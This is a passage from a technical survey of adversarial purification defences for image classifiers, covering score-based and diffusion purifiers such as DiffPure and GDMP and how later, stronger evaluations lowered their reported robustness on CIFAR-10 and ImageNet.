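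Hill and colleagues had a second explanation for the robustness, based on chaos. A system is chaotic if tiny differences between two starting points grow exponentially, and the usual measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent

λ = limit, for large t, of (1/t) · log( |δ(t)| / |δ(0)| )

where δ(t) is the difference after time t. A positive λ means chaos. In the example with two peaks, the difference between two walks with the same noise shrinks, so λ is negative. The group measured λ for their trained model while multiplying the noise term by different factors. With weak noise λ was zero, and it became positive just below a factor of 1, which is the setting the purifier uses. Realistic pictures also appeared only near this setting. Less noise gave oversaturated images, and more noise gave grainy ones.

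From this they argued that BPDA cannot obtain useful gradients. An attacker changes the image slightly at each step, and the chain magnifies the change unpredictably, so the gradient from one step is little use at the next. This would explain why attacks fail to find adversarial images, but such images may still exist.

The argument from forgetting is stronger in principle. If the clean and attacked images led to exactly the same distribution of purified images, F would give both the same label, whatever the attack. But Hill and colleagues acknowledge that chains of any practical length keep some dependence on the starting image, so some of the attack's effect may remain.

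The measured 54.90% also depends on BPDA, which treats the 1,500 steps as if they changed nothing. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, warn that this approximation can be weak for purifiers with many steps. Hill and colleagues found that more attack steps and more chains per gradient made little difference, but they tested this only with BPDA attacks.

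The defence is also slow. On a consumer graphics card, 100 chains took about 13 seconds, so the 150 chains for one small image take about 20 seconds. Evaluating the full CIFAR-10 test set under attack took two and a half days on four cards.

### Adding noise first and removing it with a score network

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, set out to shorten the chains. An energy model learns U and provides the score only as a by-product, so a small error in U can mean a large error in its gradient. They trained a network s to produce the score directly, using denoising score matching. Training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x, giving x̃, and penalises

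‖ x̃ + σ² · s(x̃) − x ‖²

The network thus learns which way to move a noisy image to recover the clean one, which is close to what a purifier has to do. For CIFAR-10, training covered 232 noise levels.

The purifier first adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel value, about eight times the 8/255 budget. Besides masking the attack, this makes the input more like the noisy images from training. The purifier then repeats

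x_{k+1} = x_k + α_k · s(x_k)

The steps follow the score as in Langevin sampling but add no further noise. The group found that accuracy rose much faster without it. Nie and colleagues later introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

The step size α_k adapts to the image. Near a peak of the density, the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the remaining distance. The purifier makes a tiny trial move of size δ = 0.00001 along the score, computes the new score s′, and sets

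α = λ · δ / ( 1 − s·s′/‖s‖² )

with λ = 0.05 (here λ is just a chosen constant). The bracket measures the fraction by which the trial move shrinks the score, and the formula scales the move up until the expected reduction is 5%. If the trial move shrinks the score by 0.01%, for example, the real step is 500 times as long. The purifier stops early once the score is almost zero. It repeats the whole process ten times with new initial noise and averages the classifier's output probabilities. More than ten runs brought no further gain.

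Yoon and colleagues report that a few steps are enough, compared with more than 1,000 in earlier methods. Running time falls by a smaller factor than the number of steps, because their network has 29.7 million parameters, against fewer than 0.7 million for the energy model, and each step needs a second evaluation for the trial move. Croce and colleagues found that the defended system takes 176 times as long as the classifier alone. Hill and colleagues had estimated that one of their chains takes as long as 50 PGD steps against a similar classifier, so 150 chains would take as long as 7,500 steps. On this rough comparison, the score-based purifier is more than 40 times faster.

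It also scored higher than the energy-based purifier. On CIFAR-10, its standard accuracy was 86.14%, and its robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT was 70.01% at 40 attack steps and 69.71% at 100. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its robust accuracy was 39.72%, compared with 26.10% for the energy-based purifier.

The reported robust accuracy of 70.01% came from an attack that averaged over 15 noise draws per step, and increasing this to 50 draws reduced it to 67.60%. The group relied on BPDA and other approximations, and Nie and colleagues point out that the memory needed for exact gradients grows with the number of network evaluations. Lee and Kim later computed gradients through the purifier, and robust accuracy fell to 33.48%.

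Yoon and colleagues also varied the amount of initial noise. The last column below is for an attack on the classifier alone.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA with EOT | Robust accuracy, purifier ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35% | 6.08% | 66.94% |
| 0.10 | 93.09% | 41.06% | 87.13% |
| 0.15 | 90.36% | 57.73% | 86.34% |
| 0.20 | 86.80% | 67.36% | 85.74% |
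| 0.25 | 86.14% | 70.01% | 83.93% |
| 0.30 | 80.98% | 69.06% | 78.89% |
| 0.40 | 77.41% | 69.67% | 75.80% |

A little noise is enough to stop an attacker who ignores the purifier. Defending against BPDA with EOT takes much more, but raising the noise level above 0.25 only lowers standard accuracy.

Without initial noise, robust accuracy under BPDA was 76.87%, higher than with any amount of noise in the table, though the comparison isn't exact because this version used hand-tuned step sizes. The figure was also misleading, because accuracy fell to 47.6% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients only from the system's outputs for many slightly altered images. When an attack without access to the network's gradients beats one with access, Athalye and colleagues take it as a sign that the defence has unusable gradients. With initial noise of 0.25, accuracy under SPSA was 80.80%, though the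 noise also makes SPSA's estimates less reliable.

To recover the lost standard accuracy, Yoon and colleagues tried adding the full noise only to suspicious images. Attacked images usually have a longer score vector than clean ones, so the purifier can test for this first and add only a fifth of the noise to images that pass. Standard accuracy rose to 95.74%, and accuracy under BPDA and EOT was 69.85%, but that attack was not designed to evade the test. Score length was not a reliable sign of the group's other attacks, which were designed to keep the score short or limit how much the purifier changes the image.

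The purifier also raised average accuracy across 15 kinds of everyday image damage, such as blur, snow and compression, from 71.89% to 77.45%. Most of the benefit came from images with added noise, where accuracy rose from 42.37% to 84.68%. But accuracy fell from 87.94% to 62.99% on foggy images and from 75.21% to 48.04% on images with reduced contrast.

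## DiffPure: partial noising and denoising with a diffusion model

Yoon and colleagues added noise to an image and then used a score network to remove it. In DiffPure (2022), Nie and colleagues instead removed the noise with the reverse process of a diffusion model, which accounts for how much noise remains at each moment and adds fresh noise along the way. They reported higher robust accuracy than the best comparable adversarially trained classifiers, and later researchers have used DiffPure as the baseline for other diffusion purifiers.

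### The algorithm

DiffPure uses a continuous time t, which runs from 0 for the original image to 1 for almost pure noise, instead of 1,000 numbered steps. The purifier first noises the attacked image x_a up to a chosen time t*:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

This is the diffusion model's usual noising formula, with ε again standing for Gaussian noise. The number α(t) now depends on a continuous noise schedule β, the rate at which noise enters the image:

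α(t) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds ), with β(s) = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

The purifier then solves a stochastic differential equation from t* back to 0:

dx = −½ β(t) · [ x + 2·s(x, t) ] dt + √β(t) · dw

The network s(x, t) estimates the score of images at noise level t. Time runs backwards, so dt is a small negative number, and dw is Gaussian noise whose variance equals the length of the time step. The first term restores the image's contrast and moves the image along the score, and the second adds fresh noise.

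This equation has no closed-form solution, so DiffPure approximates it in time steps of 0.001. Each step computes

x ← x + 0.0005 · β(t) · [ x + 2·s(x, t) ] + √(0.001 · β(t)) · z

with new Gaussian noise z. For t* = 0.1 there are 100 such steps, after which an ordinary classifier labels the result. Steps a tenth as long barely changed robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues took both the diffusion models and most of the classifiers ready-made, so the defence needed no training of its own.

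### How much noise the purifier adds

The CIFAR-10 diffusion model came from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), which sets β_min = 0.1 and β_max = 20 to match the discrete schedule of Ho and colleagues. For t* = 0.1 the integral of β is

0.1 · 0.1 + ½ · 19.9 · 0.1² = 0.1095

which gives α = exp(−0.1095) ≈ 0.896, practically the same as at step 100 of the discrete model. The noise has a standard deviation of √0.104 ≈ 0.322.

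Suppose an attacker raises a pixel value from 200 to 208. On the model's scale from −1 to 1, this is a change from 0.569 to 0.631. DiffPure scales the pixel values toward zero, which reduces these two to 0.538 and 0.598. The noise it adds typically moves either value by 0.322, or about 41 on the original scale of 0 to 255. This is 5.4 times as large as the attacker's remaining change of 0.059, so a single noisy value gives almost no evidence of whether an attack took place.

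The next table repeats the calculation for other diffusion times that Nie and colleagues used, assuming the same schedule for all their models. CelebA-HQ is a collection of large photographs of celebrities' faces.

| t* | Used for | Remaining image strength | Noise (standard deviation) | Noise relative to an 8/255 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attacks | 96.9% | 0.248 | 4.1 times |
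| 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attacks | 94.7% | 0.322 | 5.4 times |
| 0.15 | ImageNet | 88.7% | 0.461 | 8.3 times |
| 0.5 | CelebA-HQ | 28.1% | 0.960 | 54 times |

### What the two theorems prove

Nie and colleagues supported the method with two theorems. Theorem 3.1 compares the distribution p of clean images with the distribution q of attacked ones. Noising both up to time t gives p_t and q_t. The theorem measures how different they are by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p_t‖q_t), which is the average of log(p_t/q_t) over images drawn from p_t. It is zero if the distributions are identical. The proof shows that

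d/dt D(p_t‖q_t) = −½ β(t) · average of ‖∇ log p_t(x) − ∇ log q_t(x)‖²

where the average is again over images from p_t. A squared length cannot be negative, so the divergence keeps falling until the two distributions coincide. This holds for every kind of attack, given some technical conditions on how smooth the distributions are.

However, the theorem does not guarantee that the divergence is small at t*. As a simplified example, suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a clean CIFAR-10 image varies independently around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the attack always shifts every value by the full 0.063. Each value then contributes 0.79 to the divergence before noising and 0.017 at t* = 0.1. The total falls by 98%, from about 2,400 to 51, but a detector designed for this pattern could still distinguish the two distributions almost perfectly. Real attacks vary from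 image to image, which makes them harder to detect.

The theorem also concerns whole distributions, not individual images. At t = 1 the clean and attacked distributions are practically identical only because the noise has erased the picture, so the reverse process would produce a natural-looking image of some arbitrary class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the theorem does not guarantee that a purified image keeps its original class, and they call a change of class a "purification error".

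Theorem 3.2 bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

where a is the attacker's change and γ is half the integral of β up to t*. The theorem assumes that the score vector never exceeds a certain length, and C_s is twice that length. The remaining constant allows for unusually large noise in an image with d values:

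C_δ = √( 2d + 4·√(d · log(1/δ)) + 4 · log(1/δ) )

The last two terms of the bound grow with t*, so less noise gives a tighter bound. But even at t* = 0.1, the bound is so loose that an image could easily change class within it. For a CIFAR-10 image with every value changed by the full 8/255, and δ = 0.01, the first term is 3.5 and the second is 27.7. An error equal to their sum, spread evenly, would change every pixel value by 72 on the scale of 0 to 255, and the score term makes the bound even larger.

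The right-hand side is also never smaller than ‖a‖, the attacked image's distance from the clean original before purification, so the theorem cannot show that purification brings the image closer to the original. Neither theorem proves that the classifier will label a given purified image correctly.

### Choosing t*

The two theorems describe a trade-off. If t* is too small, part of the attack remains, and if it is too large, the reverse process regenerates so much of the image that the object may change. In Nie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, standard accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best t* depended on the attack and was highest, at 0.15, for StAdv, which bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern to it. Nie and colleagues attributed this to stronger perturbations needing more noise to smooth them out.

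The face images tolerated far more noise. Noising to t* = 0.5 left less than a third of the original contrast, but a classifier still recognised whether a person was wearing eyeglasses in 93.77% of the purified photographs. For smiles, which were harder to recognise, raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 increased robust accuracy from 55.73% to 59.12% but lowered standard accuracy from 89.78% to 87.62%.

The best t* also depends on how well the attacker computes gradients. Lee and Kim, who used a stronger attack and only five denoising steps, found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising as t* increased to about 0.2, twice the value in the original tests. They add that t* can't be tuned properly in general, because diffusion models are trained without adversarial examples.

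A single t* may not suit every image either. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a CIFAR-10 image of a dog that the classifier labelled a frog after purification from step 100 of 1,000, equivalent to t* = 0.1. The classifier labelled it correctly after purification from step 60, although the purified pictures can look the same to a person. For another image, step 100 added too little noise to remove the attack.

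Sun and colleagues' method first measures the length of the score vector and adds more noise when the vector is long. On CIFAR-10, this length increased consistently with the size of the attack. Yoon and colleagues had tried a similar test for suspicious images, but it chose between two noise levels instead of varying the noise with the score. Sun and colleagues report that their method raised both standard and robust accuracy for several diffusion purifiers, including under an adaptive attack.

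Nguyen and colleagues argue instead that existing purifiers use too little noise. Their purifier adds much more, then corrects the image during denoising to keep the result within a ring-shaped region around the input. The ring's outer edge keeps the picture recognisable, and the inner edge stops it from returning too close to the attacked version.

Nie and colleagues also tried choosing t* at random for each image. Drawing it from the range 0.085 to 0.115 gave a robust accuracy of 72.14%, compared with 70.64% when t* was fixed at 0.1, but a slightly wider range gave 69.21%. The results varied by one to three percentage points between runs, so randomizing t* showed no clear benefit.

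### The robustness reported in 2022

To run AutoAttack on DiffPure, an attacker needs the gradient through all the denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation would take too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which starts from the purified image and solves a second, larger stochastic differential equation from time 0 to t*. Solving this equation reconstructs the noisy images along with computing the gradient, so the computer does not have to store the images. In a one-dimensional example with a known answer, the error in the gradient shrank as the time steps became shorter.

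The attacks were still slow, so the group tested robust accuracy on a fixed random set of 512 images. They averaged each gradient over 20 noise draws, although robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack stopped falling after five draws. They ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for random defences and reported the lower accuracy. In the instructions published with their code, Nie and colleagues recommend averaging over three random seeds.

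The table compares DiffPure with the adversarially trained network that had the highest robust accuracy among those with the same design and no extra training data.

| Test | Classifier | DiffPure, standard | DiffPure, robust | Adversarial training, standard | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 87.50% | 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 91.79% | 78.32% |
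| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 64.02% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 68.46% | 39.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 66.50% | 35.50% |

DiffPure had the highest robust accuracy in every row, though only barely for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. The stated variation of ±0.39 points for the 70.64% figure, for example, covers only repeated runs. Choosing 512 images at random adds a standard error of about two points. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this error suggests, because most of the adversarially trained networks were tested on the same images.

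A bigger uncertainty is whether the adjoint gradients were accurate enough for a strong attack. Lee and Kim later used ordinary backpropagation and measured a robust accuracy of 46.84%, compared with the 70.64% reported in the DiffPure paper.

Nie and colleagues particularly emphasised attacks that a defence was not designed for. The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results with a ResNet-50 classifier. The ℓ2 budget is 1, twice the usual value. Perceptual adversarial training uses a measure of visual similarity instead of a fixed ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget.

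| Defence | Standard | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 1.0 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training against ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training against StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.125 | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

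Adversarial training protected well only against the attack used in training, whereas DiffPure withstood all three attacks with one setting. The diffusion model was not trained on any of these attacks, which supports the claim that purification generalises better. But the DiffPure figures depend on the same adjoint gradients, and its designers had already measured how t* affects robustness to each type of attack.

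On CIFAR-10, DiffPure also scored higher than the Langevin purifiers under BPDA with EOT. Its robust accuracy was 81.40%, more than 11 points above that of Yoon and colleagues' purifier. AutoAttack with adjoint gradients was a stronger test, reducing DiffPure's robust accuracy to 70.64%. On face images, DiffPure's robust accuracy for detecting eyeglasses was 90.63%, compared with 75.00% for the best purifier based on a generative adversarial network.

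Attacks that ignored the purifier had practically no effect on CIFAR-10, leaving accuracy at 89.58%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it at 85.42%, so it was weaker than the attacks that used gradients of the full defence. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence that the defence doesn't depend on unusable gradients. However, Square Attack tries a change and keeps it if the output gets worse for the defender, and random outputs make that comparison unreliable too.

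In another test, the attacker ignored the classifier and tried to make the diffusion model distort the picture as much as possible. Accuracy was 85.04%, compared with 75.91% when the same kind of attack targeted the whole system. The classifier's sensitivity to small patterns left after purification therefore still matters.

### Removing the noise from the reverse path

Diffusion models can also denoise without adding fresh noise. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* derives an ordinary differential equation that gives the same distribution of images at every noise level:

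dx = −½ β(t) · [ x + s(x, t) ] dt

The deterministic path has no noise term, and the score has half the weight it has in DiffPure's equation. *Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) explains the difference by splitting the random version into this deterministic path and Langevin dynamics at the current noise level, where the other half of the score balances the fresh noise.

Nie and colleagues compared the two versions and a Langevin purifier on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The Langevin purifier used only the same model's score for clean images.

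| Purifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin dynamics with the clean-image score | 87.36% | 38.54% |
| Random noising, deterministic denoising | 90.79% | 39.86% |
| Random noising, random denoising (DiffPure) | 89.02% | 70.64% |

The Langevin purifier and the deterministic path had similar standard accuracy to DiffPure, but their robust accuracy was about 31 points lower. Nie and colleagues suggested that the Langevin purifier handles noisy or attacked images badly because it uses the score at only one noise level. They attributed the deterministic path's weakness to its lack of randomness. However, as with other random defences, DiffPure's fresh noise may only have made the attacker's gradients less accurate.

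Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of fresh noise on MNIST and found a much smaller effect. Robust accuracy was 90.51% with no fresh noise, 92.98% with the full amount and 93.36% with three quarters of it. They used a different dataset and diffusion model, so this does not directly contradict the CIFAR-10 result. They also point out that some randomness is essential. If the noising step also follows the deterministic equation, the reverse path retraces it exactly and returns the attacked image unchanged.

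### Running time

DiffPure is slow because it runs a large network at every denoising step. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics card, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without purification and 10.56 seconds at t* = 0.1, about 190 times as long. An ImageNet image took 17.14 seconds at t* = 0.15. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that this rules out real-time use. They also acknowledged that DiffPure is sensitive to colour and cannot correct damage that affects an image's colours.

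Purification may not need so many steps. Zhang and colleagues found that reducing them from 100 to 25 lowered robust accuracy only from 89.32% to 88.04%, even with the simplest numerical solver. The same reduction made images generated from pure noise much worse. They attribute the difference to numerical errors, which accumulate less in purification because it starts from a lightly noised picture. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet picture for DiffPure on a newer H100 card and 1.08 seconds for their own 29-step purifier.

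### GDMP: guidance towards the attacked image

*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar purifier, GDMP, in the same month as DiffPure. GDMP is meant to avoid the trade-off in t* in two ways. First, it repeats the whole process with less noise per round, for example four rounds of 36 steps on CIFAR-10. The noise in each of these rounds has a standard deviation of about 0.13, roughly twice the 8/255 budget, and later rounds can remove any of the attack that survives earlier ones.

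Second, it guides the denoising towards the input. The attacked image differs only slightly from the clean one in its pixel values, so staying near it should preserve the content. At each step, an ordinary diffusion model draws the next image from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance Σ. GDMP shifts the mean to

μ − s_t · Σ · ∇D(x_t, x_a,t)

where x_t is the current image and x_a,t is the attacked image with noise added up to the same level. D measures how different the two are, either by mean squared error or by SSIM, a measure of structural similarity. The strength of the guidance is

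s_t = a · 3√(1−α) / (b√α)

where b is the attack budget and a is a constant set by experiment. This compares the largest likely noise value with the largest remaining change from the attack. Guidance is therefore strong while noise hides the attack and weaker towards the end. Wang and colleagues warned that too much guidance would preserve the attack along with the picture.

GDMP had 93.5% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the attacker ignored the purifier, guidance with SSIM raised robust accuracy from 88.74% to 90.10%. Under BPDA with EOT, GDMP with two rounds of 50 steps had a robust accuracy of 79.83%. On ImageNet, its robust accuracy was 70.94%, but the attacker again ignored the purifier, so the figure is not comparable with DiffPure's results under AutoAttack.

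Lee and Kim then attacked GDMP with gradients through a shortened version of the purifier:

| Guidance | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The three versions performed almost the same under BPDA. Guidance improved standard accuracy, but the stronger attack showed that it greatly reduced robustness, as one would expect if guidance pulls the purified image back towards the attacked image.

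## How DiffPure's measured robustness fell

In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Later groups tested the same purifier with better gradients and stricter ways of counting errors, and got mostly between 17% and 51%. They used either WideResNet-28-10 or the larger WideResNet-70-16 as the classifier. Each test used only 256 or 512 images, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little.

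### The adjoint gradient

Lee and Kim pointed out that the adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues had used, gives the exact gradient only in theory. In practice a numerical solver reconstructs the noisy intermediate images, and its errors carry over into the gradient. The one-dimensional check in the DiffPure paper is weak evidence that the gradient is accurate for images with 3,072 values.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a "surrogate process", which relies on a diffusion model's ability to remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The defender still runs the full purifier, but the attacker computes the gradient through a version with few enough steps for ordinary backpropagation. At most twenty steps fitted into 40 gigabytes of graphics memory. The surrogate's gradient is also approximate, but under PGD with averaged gradients it reduced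 DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% for the adjoint method.

Evaluation with the adjoint method had also overestimated the robustness of SODEF, a purifier that does not use diffusion. SODEF's robust accuracy was 57.76% with adjoint gradients, compared with 53.69% for the classifier alone, so it seemed to help. With ordinary backpropagation through the whole defence, its robust accuracy was 49.28%, so SODEF made the classifier less robust.

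Purifiers whose designers had relied on BPDA to test them lost even more robustness when attacks used gradients through the purifier. GDMP's robust accuracy fell to 24.06%, and that of the score-based purifier by Yoon and colleagues fell to 33.48%. DISCO, which predicts clean colour values without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero.

Measured robustness also depended on the attack. With the better gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD. Sitawarin and colleagues had already found AutoAttack unreliable against random transformations, and Lee and Kim recommended PGD with averaged gradients for evaluating diffusion purifiers.

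These results put DiffPure about 17 points behind an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, instead of five ahead. That network kept 63.38% accuracy under AutoAttack, the stronger attack against it. The other comparisons changed less. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure scored 79.45% and the best adversarially trained network of the same design scored 78.80%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier, DiffPure scored 38.71% and adversarial training 39.11%, although the attack took only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

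Lee and Kim also put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier. This lowered the classifier's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24% with the usual amount of noise, and to 52.97% with noise up to step 200. They then designed a purifier that runs eight rounds, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the last ones, and combines ten such runs. It reached a robust accuracy of 55.82% with WideResNet-28-10, nine points more than DiffPure but less than adversarial training.

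### Exact gradients through every step

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) backpropagates through all of DiffPure's steps without keeping every intermediate calculation, which would take too much memory. It stores only the noisy image after each step. Working backwards, it then recomputes the calculations for one step at a time, uses them for the gradient and discards them. This takes extra computation, but the memory for the calculations doesn't grow with the number of steps.

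They also worried that the gradient would vanish while passing through thousands of network layers. Their attack therefore has an additional objective that disturbs the denoising at intermediate steps, so that some of the gradient passes through fewer layers. They report that robust accuracy was lower than under earlier attacks, by over 20% on CIFAR-10 and over 10% on ImageNet. Later tests suggest that the exact gradients made the attack more effective, while the additional objective didn't help.

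Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, attacked DiffPure using exact gradients and PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step. DiffPure's robust accuracy with WideResNet-70-16 was 45.83%, compared with 51.13% in Lee and Kim's test of the same classifier. Doubling the draws gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so this type of attack had apparently reached its limit. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the 45.83% as consistent with other evidence that the original tests had overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in such tests.

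Li and colleagues also repeated Nie and colleagues' comparison between random and deterministic denoising. With exact gradients, robust accuracy was 45.83% for random denoising and 41.21% for deterministic denoising, so the gap shrank from about 31 points to less than five. The deterministic version was also much easier to speed up. With a single denoising step, it still had 41.41% robust accuracy, whereas random denoising had a standard accuracy of only 17.58%. However, both versions still add random noise at the start, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues, based on tests without any randomness, that randomness is the main source of DiffPure's robustness.

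### Repeated submissions

All these tests purified the finished adversarial image once and recorded whether the classifier got it right. One trial is enough for a classifier without randomness, because it always gives the same answer for the same image. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so an attacker whose image fails can submit it again and may succeed on a later attempt. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of logging in to a system, where the attacker needs to succeed only once.

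If each purification of an image leads to an error with probability p, the chance of at least one error in M submissions is

1 − (1 − p)^M

For p = 10%, the risk grows as follows:

| Submissions | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Purifying each image once and averaging the results doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. Suppose a test finds 60% robust accuracy. If 40% of the images always fail and the others never do, ten submissions of each image still break only 40% of them. But if every image fails 40% of the time, ten submissions break 99.4%. To distinguish between these cases, a tester has to purify each image many times.

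Wang, Fu and colleagues purified each image ten times and reported the average accuracy across purifications and the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly all ten times. For DiffPure with WideResNet-70-16, average accuracy under attack was 42.54%, fairly close to the 45.83% from the single-purification test, but worst-case accuracy was 22.66%. About 46% of the images were misclassified after some purifications but not others. Even without an attack, average accuracy was 90.98% and worst-case accuracy was 76.56%. The low worst-case accuracy under attack is therefore partly due to purification errors that occur even without an attack.

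The group also changed how the attack combines gradients. Expectation over transformation assumes that one change to the image can fool the classifier in most noise draws. If different draws need different changes, their gradients partly cancel when averaged. DiffHammer is designed to identify the largest group of draws with a shared weakness and give those draws more weight. To save time, it also sends the combined gradient back through only one representative purification instead of all ten. Under ordinary PGD with averaged gradients, robust accuracy was 52.73% on average and 31.05% in the worst case, about ten and eight points higher than under DiffHammer.

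Resubmission also weakens the argument for adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier. One such classifier had a robust accuracy of 60.0% by itself, no matter how many times the attacker resubmitted an image. With DiffPure in front of it, the lowest average robust accuracy was 51.75%, and only about 35% of images were classified correctly after every one of ten purifications.

### DiffBreak and the majority vote

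In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors even in the supposedly exact gradients of earlier tests. Some programs rounded the time steps differently in the forward and backward passes, so the gradient was for a slightly different calculation. Tests of guided purifiers such as GDMP left out part of the input's influence on the guidance. Many tests also averaged over too few noise draws because they processed the draws one after another. Their software corrects these faults and handles up to 128 draws for a CIFAR-10 image.

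With one purification per image, DiffPure's robustness was 48.05% after only ten attack steps using the corrected gradients. Earlier tests gave 46.84% and 45.83%, so the single-purification result seems fairly stable at somewhat below 50%. The stricter counts changed much more. With WideResNet-28-10, only 30.86% of images survived 20 purifications of the finished adversarial image. With WideResNet-70-16, the worst-case figure over ten purifications was 17.19%. When Kassis and colleagues ran DiffHammer with their corrected gradients, the worst-case figure fell to 10.16%, from 22.66% in the original test.

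The attack behind the 17.19% figure checked ten purifications after each of up to 100 steps and stopped at the first error, so an image could have many more than ten chances to fail. Under the weak BPDA attack, DiffPure classified 72.27% of images correctly by majority vote over ten purifications, but only 32.81% when a single error counted as failure. A low worst-case figure can therefore come from lucky draws over many tries, even if the attack does not work reliably.

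Kassis and colleagues proposed a majority vote as a defence, in which the system purifies an image several times, classifies each result and returns the most common label. Hill and colleagues, and Yoon and colleagues, had averaged over runs for similar reasons. Voting almost eliminates errors that are rare in single runs. If each purification fails 10% of the time, at least six out of ten fail in only about one in 7,000 submissions, so the attacker gains very little by trying again. But if the attack makes each purification fail 60% of the time, at least six out of ten fail in 63% of submissions, and voting offers no protection.

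Against the corrected attack, the majority vote classified 39.45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, more than twice the worst-case figure but no better than a single purification. Lee and Kim had similarly found that combining several runs raised standard accuracy, by 8.17 points in one case, but left robust accuracy about the same. Voting mainly stops attackers from benefiting from luck, and it multiplies computation by the number of purifications.

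The following table collects the CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure at 8/255. "All correct" means that a single error counts as a successful attack.

| Study | Classifier | Gradient | Purifications judged | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Adjoint method | 1 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | Adjoint method | 1 | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | Through a shortened purifier | 1 | 46.84% |
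| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | Through a shortened purifier | 1 | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Exact | 1 | 45.83% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Through one representative draw | 10, average | 42.54% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Through one representative draw | 10, all correct | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Exact, corrected | 20, all correct | 30.86% |
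| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Exact, corrected | 10, all correct | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Exact, corrected | 10, majority vote | 39.45% |

GDMP did worse than DiffPure in the same tests, with an accuracy of 7.03% in the worst case and 16.80% by majority vote. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and eight purifications per image, DiffPure's accuracy with WideResNet-50-2 was 12.11% in the worst case and 29.69% by majority vote. With DeiT-S, it was 21.09% and 32.81%. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39% for WideResNet-50-2 and 43.18% for DeiT-S. When Kassis and colleagues limited the attack by perceived similarity instead of a pixel budget, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy was between 0% and 3.13% on both datasets.

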